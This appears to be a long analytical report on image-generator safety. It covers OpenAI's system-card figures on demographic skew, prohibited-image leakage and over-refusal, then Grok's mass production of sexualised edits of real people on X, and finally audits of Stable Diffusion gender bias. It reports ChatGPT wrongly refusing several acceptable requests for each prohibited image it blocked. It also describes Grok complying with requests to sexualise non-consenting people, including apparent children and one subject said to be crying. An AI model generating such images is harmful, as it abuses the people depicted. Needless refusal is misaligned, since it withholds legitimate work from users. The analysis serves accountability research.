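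The most serious practical weakness of rewriting prompts is that it leaves the image model unchanged. The correction disappears when the developer deletes the instruction, as OpenAI apparently did within a few months of launch, or when a request fails to trigger it. The language model can also add stereotypes. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) found that systems using a language model to interpret prompts had larger demographic skews than systems without one. Removing the default instructions, which told the language model how to interpret and expand prompts, reduced the gender associations in the text passed to the image model. Adding an instruction about diversity might have helped, but the finding gives reason to doubt that rewriting is neutral by default.

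Developers of even a careful system have to decide when variety is appropriate. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) disputes Google's assumption that some cases should "clearly" not show a range of people, citing the acclaimed musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play the Founding Fathers. But *Hamilton*'s creators chose that casting and its audiences knew about it. Someone who asked Gemini for a German soldier from the Second World War had not chosen to vary the soldier's race, and a viewer who knew little history might have taken the picture as accurate.

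## 2025 to 2026: What OpenAI's own tests report

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. In the system card, OpenAI compared the new generator's pictures with DALL·E 3's, and so published for the first time its own count of the people DALL·E 3 drew.

OpenAI used prompts that did not specify gender or race. Some asked for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others for a group, such as three construction workers. An automated evaluation then sorted the people in the pictures into categories.

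| | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, group | GPT-4o, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

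(The shares of men and women in DALL·E 3's groups add up to only 96%, which OpenAI does not explain.)

GPT-4o drew more women than DALL·E 3 did, but when a prompt asked for one person, that person was still a man about four times in five. It also drew fewer white people. Black people, who had been almost absent, made up most of the difference, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Confusion between East Asian and Southeast Asian faces cannot explain that fall, because the two groups' combined share fell too.

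The comparison may also overstate GPT-4o's improvement over DALL·E 3. By January 2024, OpenAI had dropped ChatGPT's instruction to vary the descent and gender of people in images. If OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 without that instruction, the late-2023 version, which had it, might have scored higher.

### Most prompts still gave one gender

OpenAI also reported the entropy of the pictures, from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares. For GPT-4o's pictures of one person, the entropy for gender was 0.27, up from 0.17 for DALL·E 3. That is surprisingly low, since a split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of

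−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

The figures probably differ because 0.74 is the entropy of all the pictures pooled together, while OpenAI measured entropy within each set of pictures made with the same prompt. If GPT-4o had drawn 79% men for every prompt, the entropy within each prompt would also have been about 0.74. If it had drawn only men for 79% of the prompts and only women for the rest, the entropy would have been 0. The reported 0.27 is closer to the second case.

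Another of OpenAI's figures supports this. When OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, 46% of the prompts produced both men and women. The other 54% produced one gender every time, so their entropy is 0. For the average over all prompts to be 0.27, the mixed prompts must average about 0.59 (0.27/0.46), which is close to the entropy of a set of 17 men and 3 women.

The following 100 imaginary prompts would come close to all three published figures:

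| Number of prompts | Men in 20 pictures | Women in 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 20 | 0 |
| 37 | 17 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 17 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |

Men make up 79% of these pictures, 46 of the prompts are mixed, and the average entropy is 0.28. Other arrangements would fit these figures too, but in all of them most prompts give only one gender and the typical mixed prompt is lopsided. By the same calculation, 35% of DALL·E 3's prompts were mixed, typically at about 18 to 2. GPT-4o therefore improved slightly in both respects.

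Race varied more within a single prompt than gender did. GPT-4o drew people of more than one race for 85% of the prompts, compared with 52% for DALL·E 3. Its entropy for race was 0.36, against about 0.53 for all the pictures pooled, a much smaller gap than the one for gender. The role in the prompt therefore did more to fix a person's gender than their race, and a user who asked for the same kind of worker several times would often have seen people of different races but only one gender.

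The results for groups look much better. The entropy for gender was 0.95, and every prompt produced both men and women. But a prompt for groups can easily produce both, because twenty pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people. Even if each worker had only a 10% chance of being a woman, all 60 would be men less than once in 500 tries. The entropy is better evidence that the groups were fairly even. Baum and Villasenor had noticed a similar effect when asking DALL·E 3 for "a group of" people.

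OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o still favoured men and said it would measure its progress by entropy and the share of mixed prompts. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

### Pictures that should not vary

OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, which had embarrassed Google in 2024. It used prompts whose subjects should all share the same attributes, such as "the founding fathers", and measured how often the people pictured had the attributes it expected. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%.

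A model that drew white men for every prompt would score very well on the founding fathers, so this score means little without the figures on variety. GPT-4o improved on both measures, which is evidence that a model can draw more varied doctors without making its historical images less accurate. The evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts and gave only two examples.

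OpenAI considers the test "saturated", meaning it can no longer distinguish between good models. The remaining 3% could be real errors or mistakes by the classifier. The test excludes requests that state a person's race or gender. If a user asks for a Black founding father, OpenAI wants the model to draw one.

### Blocking more, and refusing more

OpenAI used three sets of requests to test whether GPT-4o would produce prohibited images. Outside testers wrote the first set while trying to defeat the safeguards, and a language model generated the second from OpenAI's policies. The third consisted of prompts "reflecting real-world scenarios". OpenAI ran each set twice, once with only the prompt and output filters and once with ChatGPT also able to refuse.

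| Requests | Prohibited image, filters only | Prohibited image, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Letting ChatGPT refuse requests cut failures on the outside testers' requests by about a third but more than doubled over-refusals. If OpenAI calculated both rates over the same set of requests, then for each prohibited image it prevented, ChatGPT wrongly refused about five acceptable requests from the testers' set and more than eleven from the automatically generated set.

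Whether these refusals are justified depends on the images they prevent. Refusing five cartoons may be justified if it prevents one sexual picture of a real person, but not if it prevents one slightly too bloody battle scene. OpenAI grouped violent, abusive and hateful images together. On the outside testers' requests in this group, the full set of safeguards still let through 4.8% and wrongly refused 20.5%. For erotic images, the safeguards let through 2.1% and wrongly refused 11.6%.

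Prohibited images appeared more than twice as often in the real-world set as in the outside testers' set, which is surprising because the testers were deliberately trying to defeat the filters. OpenAI wanted the real-world set to be representative of live use, but it also drew the examples from its safety categories, so they were probably sensitive requests rather than a sample of everything people ask for. One possible explanation for the higher rate is that the filters detected obvious attacks more easily than requests in ordinary wording. The very low rate of wrongful refusals is consistent with this, since the system seems to have blocked few of the real-world requests at all.

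Some of the scores also look more precise than they are. For pictures giving instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI reported that 99.9% of results were safe on one set of 25 examples. A single failure would have lowered the score to 96%. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs, but it did not say so.

### A looser rule for public figures

DALL·E 3's safeguards were meant to block all pictures of public figures. With GPT-4o, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they broke another rule, such as those on sexual, hateful or violent content. OpenAI gave education, history, satire and political speech as reasons for the change. Public figures can ask OpenAI to block pictures of them.

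The argument for the new rule is that a complete ban blocks a harmless cartoon of a president along with a sexual deepfake. But the old rule was simpler to enforce, since a filter only had to recognize the person, and now it must also classify what the picture shows the person doing. The opt-out works only for people who know about it, and some will learn of it only after a damaging picture has spread.

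The change also means that many of the pictures of public figures that OpenAI counted as failures in DALL·E 3 would have been acceptable in GPT-4o.

OpenAI was much stricter about children. At launch, GPT-4o could not edit realistic photographs of them, and a classifier checked every uploaded image for children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97% of the realistic children. But one in five of the images it labelled as a realistic child showed something else, and it correctly identified only 78% of the realistic adults. OpenAI had set it to treat borderline cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves. That seems a small drawback given that the classifier missed only about 3% of the children.

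### How the filters worked together in Images 2.0

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It could produce more realistic pictures than earlier models, and OpenAI warned that without safeguards, people could use it to make more convincing deepfakes of real people and events.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers check each request before it reaches the image generator. A model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then checks the inputs and the finished picture.

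OpenAI tested these layers with 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited images and recorded what each layer would have caught. An automated grader judged every picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus, which classed 685 pictures as prohibited. The image check would have caught 598 of them and the prompt check 529, with a large overlap.

OpenAI also tested "thinking mode", in which the system reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. This mode produced so few prohibited images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough for a useful measurement.

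| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |

Without the prompt check, 87 prohibited pictures would have reached users in standard mode instead of 27. But the two checks tended to miss the same pictures. If their mistakes had been unrelated, only about 20 would have got past both.

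### 0.9% or 3.9%?

The filters missed 27 of the prohibited pictures, or 3.9%. Those 27 failures are 0.9% of all the pictures generated, which is the chance that a hostile prompt from this set leads to a prohibited picture on the user's screen.

The first figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 requests for pictures of teapots, the 27 failures would have been about 0.4% of all the pictures, but the filters would still have missed 3.9% of the prohibited ones.

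Thinking mode shows why both figures matter. Only 0.8% of its pictures were prohibited and got past the filters, slightly less than in standard mode. But the filters missed 12.5% of the prohibited pictures, more than three times the share in standard mode. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so only 6.7% of its pictures were prohibited, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The remaining prohibited pictures were harder to catch, perhaps because the model had already avoided producing the obvious ones.

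The two modes were about equally safe for users on these prompts, but they have different weaknesses for OpenAI. Standard mode relies on its filters to stop more than a fifth of the pictures, so a fault in the filters would matter a great deal. Thinking mode relies more on the model's own judgement, and a user who got around that judgement would face filters that performed worse in this test.

As with the DALL·E 3 tests, the true failure rates would be higher than reported if the grader and the filters miss the same kinds of images.

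### Images 2.5

OpenAI published the next card on September 8, 2026, with ChatGPT Images 2.5. The system now checks an uploaded image and the user's instructions together, because an edit that is harmless on a cartoon may be abusive on a photograph of a real person.

OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Every prompt was again an attempt to produce a prohibited image.

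| Type of prompt | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: prohibited picture shown | Flare: shown | Images 2.0: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
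| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

Both new versions showed fewer prohibited pictures overall than Images 2.0, but failures were so rare that none of the differences in that measure was statistically significant. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual images would fit 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The percentages for extremism would fit 39 prompts, with a single failure, by Images 2.0.

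OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different results. Suppose Images 2.0 failed on four sexual prompts and Sunburst failed on one of the same four. The models then differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. If neither model were better, a result at least that one-sided would occur 25% of the time, as often as three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

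This doesn't mean that Images 2.5 is no safer than Images 2.0, only that the test was too small to tell.

The improvement was clearer in the pictures the models drew. Sunburst produced safe pictures for 77.0% of the hostile prompts and Flare for 79.4%, up from 75.2% for Images 2.0. Both increases were statistically significant. OpenAI made about 60 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so it could expect around three significant results by chance, but it got twelve. The twelve are not independent, because a system that makes more safe pictures usually has fewer to block, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

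In most categories, Sunburst responded to a hostile prompt with a safe picture more than 70% of the time. For sexual prompts it did so only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards had to block almost all of the other pictures. They did this well in the test, but the system depends heavily on them to stop sexual images.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The overall failure rates in the three cards may not be comparable. GPT-4o's rate was 2.9% on the outside testers' requests, Images 2.0's was 0.9%, and Images 2.5's was 1.09% or 1.41%. If the rates were comparable, they would suggest a large improvement followed by a small decline.

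Failure rates from different OpenAI cards are not directly comparable. Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 0.9% in its own card and 1.64% in the card for Images 2.5. The second set of prompts may have been harder, or the grader or the safeguards may have changed. OpenAI notes that its findings apply to one fixed set of prompts and to the particular safeguards it tested. When it gave both generations the same prompts, the newer models no longer appeared worse and had slightly lower failure rates.

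GPT-4o's results are even harder to compare with the later ones, because by the time of Images 2.0 OpenAI had switched from checking pictures against a list of forbidden categories to judging the risk of real harm. A picture that belonged to a forbidden category but seemed unlikely to hurt anyone might have failed the old evaluation but passed the new one.

OpenAI also did not report over-refusal in the 2026 cards, although it had done so for GPT-4o. The prompts for Images 2.0 and 2.5 were all attempts to get prohibited images, so the results do not measure how often either system refused legitimate requests, such as those for a medical diagram or a picture of a historical battle.

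### What the rates mean for ordinary use

People were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models by November 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), up from more than 3 billion two months earlier (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026).

The failure rate of about 1% comes from test prompts that are nothing like most people's requests. Applying it to 4 billion images a week would therefore give a seriously misleading figure of 40 million prohibited pictures. To estimate the real number, we would need to know how common prompts like those in the tests are on the live service.

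About 40,000 prohibited pictures would reach users each week if one request in 1,000 were like those in the test, or about 400 if one in 100,000 were. Innocent requests that produce prohibited pictures, and people who keep rewording a request until it works, would add to these totals.

OpenAI could narrow this range by having people check a random sample of the pictures users receive and publishing the results. The violation rate it published for DALL·E 2 in May 2022 had gaps, but it was based on real use.

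### No count of who appears

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no demographic results, such as the shares of men and women or a racial breakdown, and no test of historical accuracy. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would judge its progress by entropy and the share of mixed prompts, but the cards include neither.

Despite the omission, OpenAI may have kept working on the problem and measuring it without publishing the results. But outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether the additional training OpenAI planned in 2025 made any difference. Researchers who audited GPT Image 1.5, released between GPT-4o and Images 2.0, found that it still produced mostly images of white people when their prompts named no group.

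OpenAI did add new kinds of test. For Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to check whether the model's diagrams could help a novice produce dangerous substances, and in a few cases the expert thought they could. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological safety policy specifically for images and tested its filter on 772 examples. Such a diagram could do far more damage than a stereotyped portrait, so it makes sense to give biological risks priority. But testing for biological risks and testing for stereotypes need different skills and share few resources. OpenAI had already built an automated evaluation of gender, race and skin tone for GPT-4o, and running it again would probably have taken little effort.

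The most recent system card accompanied Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, summarizes the card's contents as "model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards, and image provenance". The summary does not mention demographic balance, but OpenAI could have included it under safety evaluations, as it treated bias as a safety risk in the GPT-4o card.

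## 2025 to 2026: Grok's sexualised images and the limits announced for them

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok how to alter it, and Grok would publish the result under the original post. Outsiders could therefore count pictures that real users had requested, whereas OpenAI's failure rates come from test prompts.

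xAI already allowed more sexual content than its main competitors. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" on Grok's website, which could produce adult images including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms. X nevertheless said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content".

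That combination is hard to enforce. A developer that forbids all nudity can train an output filter to recognize it. If the developer allows nudity but forbids sexual pictures of unwilling people, the system must also determine whether the person is real and has consented, which the finished picture doesn't show. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests that the person is real, but it doesn't show whether they consented.

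### The wave of edited photographs

Requests to undress people in photographs increased during December. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a few days later the account wrote, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok is a chatbot that writes its own replies, so neither post is good evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

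On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so most of the people asking for these pictures did not have to defeat a filter. In 2024, users competing to get around Microsoft Designer's safeguards had to search for wording that worked.

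Musk first responded by threatening users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This relied on X to find and remove pictures that its own chatbot had just published. *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes a 23-year-old student who found that two strangers had used Grok to alter a picture of her and her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no reply, and the images were still up when Bloomberg published its report.

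### How many of the pictures were sexualized

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualized. Bouchaud (2026) classified 20,000 images in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and gave the results to Bloomberg. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each made their own estimate.

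| | Period | Images analysed | Share counted as sexualized | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | 53% (people in "minimal attire") | None |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Not given | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million |
| CCDH, in Conger and colleagues | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | 65% | 3 million |

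Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour became the best known during the first days of the scandal, partly because the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. But The Star does not explain how Oh classified the pictures, and the figure is hard to reconcile with later ones from the New York Times. If 85% of that day's images were sexualized, Oh saw about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the New York Times figures average about 20,000. Oh's collection may have missed much of the output, in which case 6,700 is too low.

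Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, gave a much smaller estimate. It found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative. It counted only the images it had observed, on the day the surge began, and it looked for images made without consent, a narrower category than sexualized images.

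The estimate of three million has the clearest method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* that CCDH, with help from an AI classifier, counted 12,995 of the sample as sexualized. It then scaled that proportion up to all 4.6 million images. Sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 either way.

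The estimate of three million depends heavily on CCDH's definition, which included photorealistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH did not look at the requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures Grok invented from text alone. It would also include pictures made for people who asked to see themselves in a swimsuit. Three million is a reasonable estimate of sexualized pictures, but the number made without consent must be lower, and nobody has measured how much lower.

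Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was uncommon. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. These figures are indirect evidence because they cover all requests, including ordinary questions. Still, "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most prominent words in the requests for images.

The New York Times count is lower than CCDH's mainly because it was limited to images of women. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The 1.8 million total includes men and children only where the first model mistook them for women. Two teams using different classifiers both estimated that Grok produced well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks, and I would trust that order of magnitude more than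 either total.

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without allowing for mistakes about age. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among 20,000, which would give about 7,000 if extrapolated in the same way. That sample covered an earlier period and was not random, so it does not refute CCDH's estimate, but it shows how much the figure depends on the method. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate and CCDH's category is broader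 than the legal one.

Even the lowest of these figures is serious. X was also slow to remove the images. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible.

### The paid-only limit

On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

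This limit reduced the number of people who could request images but did not change what Grok would draw for those who still could. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, Grok's output would have fallen from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000, which is still three times the daily average before Musk's post.

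Requiring a subscription makes users easier to identify, which might deter some of them. It also meant X was charging for a feature people were using to abuse others.

### What X restricted on January 14

Five days later X announced limits on the pictures themselves. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the statement, which contained two measures that applied to different parts of the service.

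| | Grok's public account on X | Grok's chat inside X | Separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | Blocked for all users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes | Blocked where illegal | Blocked where illegal | Not mentioned |

X did not name the countries where it considered such images illegal. A reader told only that X had stopped Grok from undressing people could easily have missed how much the limits did not cover. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis.

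AI Forensics found that the share of pictures from Grok's public account showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that period came before the announcement, so it is unclear how much the new filter contributed. X may have switched it on early, and the paid-only limit may have driven away many of the people who wanted such pictures. Either way, far fewer sexualized images were appearing under people's posts, where their friends and colleagues would see them.

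Conger and colleagues found the filter fairly literal. Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other kinds of swimwear.

Outside Grok's public account, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and reported that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It gave no exact share and did not explain how it chose the conversations, so the result is not a reliable guide to how most people used Grok. Much of the content may also have been within xAI's rules, which allowed adult images. The more important findings were deepfakes of political figures and images of people who appeared to be minors, which AI Forensics passed to the French authorities.

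The next day, Grok refused a Euronews reporter's request for a sexual image and said that xAI had blocked such images of real people, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. A single refusal is weak evidence, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence.

### Nine reporters test the chatbot

Reuters ran a more systematic test and published it on February 3 as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Six male and three female reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters had agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the photographs showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

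The request to Grok stated that the person had not agreed, so this design removes the uncertainty about consent that affects the large counts.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results of both rounds:

| | January 14 to 16 | January 27 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In one case, Grok continued to produce images after a reporter said the subject had seen the earlier ones and was crying.

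The lower rate in the second round may reflect a change to Grok, but X and xAI would not say whether they had made one. If nothing had changed, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. Some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation, so the results are less informative than 98 separate attempts would be.

Grok failed to produce a sexualized image of the person 24 times over the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it gave no response, showed a generic error, or drew somebody else. Some of these failures may have been safeguards working silently, and others may have been ordinary faults.

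Reuters then sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. OpenAI still found occasional sexual images getting through in its own tests, but the comparison shows that a developer could have been expected to stop requests this blunt. When Bloomberg tested ChatGPT in early January, it said it could not edit photos of real people into sexualized clothing at all. That rule turns away a few people who want such a picture of themselves, but it is simpler to apply because the system never has to judge whether someone has agreed.

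xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. It repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies", the same response Euronews had received.

The Reuters results do not contradict X's announcement. The reporters confirmed that the public account had stopped producing sexualized images in such numbers, but the chatbot kept making them. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so many of the pictures may have been legal. The test shows that xAI had put its strictest limit on one place where people used Grok, while the system behind it would still make the pictures elsewhere, and users could then post them publicly.

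### From spring to December 2026

In spring 2026, NBC News identified dozens of AI-made sexualized images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualized images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. Social Media Today reported that users had recently shared some of the links on X. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

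The January estimates of millions of images can't be compared with the dozens found later, because the estimates covered nearly everything Grok's account posted, while the later reviews covered whatever reporters could find. The later reviews show that the problem continued, but nobody outside xAI can tell how large it still is. The January counts were possible only because Grok posted publicly, and moving the activity into private chats made it harder to see and measure.

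No regulator has yet decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12 but concluded in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no finding on those duties. On January 26 the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That investigation was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle noted that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect that week.

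## 2025 to 2026: Who appears when the prompt names no group

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not count who appears in the pictures, so evidence on whether newer models draw a wider range of people has to come from outside audits. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, September 2026) made the most direct comparison, giving four successive versions of Stable Diffusion the same neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". The prompts covered 20 occupations in five wordings each, and each version produced 20 pictures per prompt, or 2,000 per version and 8,000 in total. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled the gender and race of the people in them.

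### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

| | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all jobs | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average distance from an even split, in points | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Shortfall of women against the US workforce, in points | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| The same, in ten jobs traditionally done by women | 41.1 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 26.0 |
| White people | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

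The newest version looks clearly better than the others on the first row, but it is no better than the oldest on the second, which measures how one-sided each job is, whether toward men or women. Version 3 Medium drew far more women as teachers and social workers, but other jobs became more one-sided. Pilots, for example, went from 80–88% men in the earlier versions to 98%.

The workforce figures show the same pattern. Women's shortfall shrank in the jobs women traditionally do. In the other ten jobs, the averages imply no progress, with a shortfall of about 13 points for version 1.5 and 15 points for 3 Medium. Scientists had one of the largest gaps. Women are 48% of American scientists in the broad official category, which includes psychologists, but 1–18% of the scientists in the pictures.

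Gupta and Brown also made 100 pictures with GPT-image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to software developers. They used five jobs and one prompt wording. DeepFace labelled an average of 70% of the people as men, compared with about 84% for the open models. It labelled all 20 construction workers and 16 of the 20 programmers as men. With only 20 pictures per job, the true share for any one job could easily differ by 20 points. The researchers also chose these jobs because they considered the open models most stereotyped on them, which biases the comparison in favour of GPT-image-1.

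### Did the software mistake women for men?

In the audit, men made up 57.6% of the people shown in jobs traditionally done by women. Between 35% and 42% of nurses were men, depending on the version, whereas almost every nurse in the 2022 and 2023 audits was a woman.

People who labelled newer pictures by eye still found that nearly all of SDXL's nurses were women. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, sorted 15,000 pictures of hospital staff by hand, and all 500 of SDXL's nurses were women. Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025), in *T2IBias*, had nine people label pictures made with the prompt "A photo of a nurse", one of the five wordings that Gupta and Brown used, and nearly all of SDXL's nurses were women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) covered 3.2 million pictures from several models, including Stable Diffusion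 3 Medium, and found that about 96% of the people in nursing jobs were women.

DeepFace is a likely reason for the difference. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts specifying gender. DeepFace correctly classified 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women. At that rate, it would label about half the people in an all-female set of images as men.

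Gupta and Brown considered this possibility and rejected it, arguing that the error would have to be consistently in one direction and implausibly large. Doh and colleagues found such an error. DeepFace has been more accurate in other tests. Wei, Gulati and colleagues measured its accuracy on gender at 81.3% on a mix of images from eight open models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026). *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 92.7% for two recent models. FairFace scored above 99% in both tests.

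A rough correction shows what is at stake. Suppose that all of SDXL's nurses were really women and that DeepFace called 40% of them men. If it made the same mistake with women in every job and never mistook a man for a woman, then

true share of men = (reported share − 40) / 60

with the shares as percentages. The 57.6% in women's traditional jobs would fall to about 29%, and the surprising majority of men would disappear. SDXL's overall share of men would fall from 81% to 68%. But a reported 97% for programmers would only fall to 95%, and a reported 82% for scientists to 70%. The finding that Stable Diffusion draws too many men in science and technology therefore survives even a large error.

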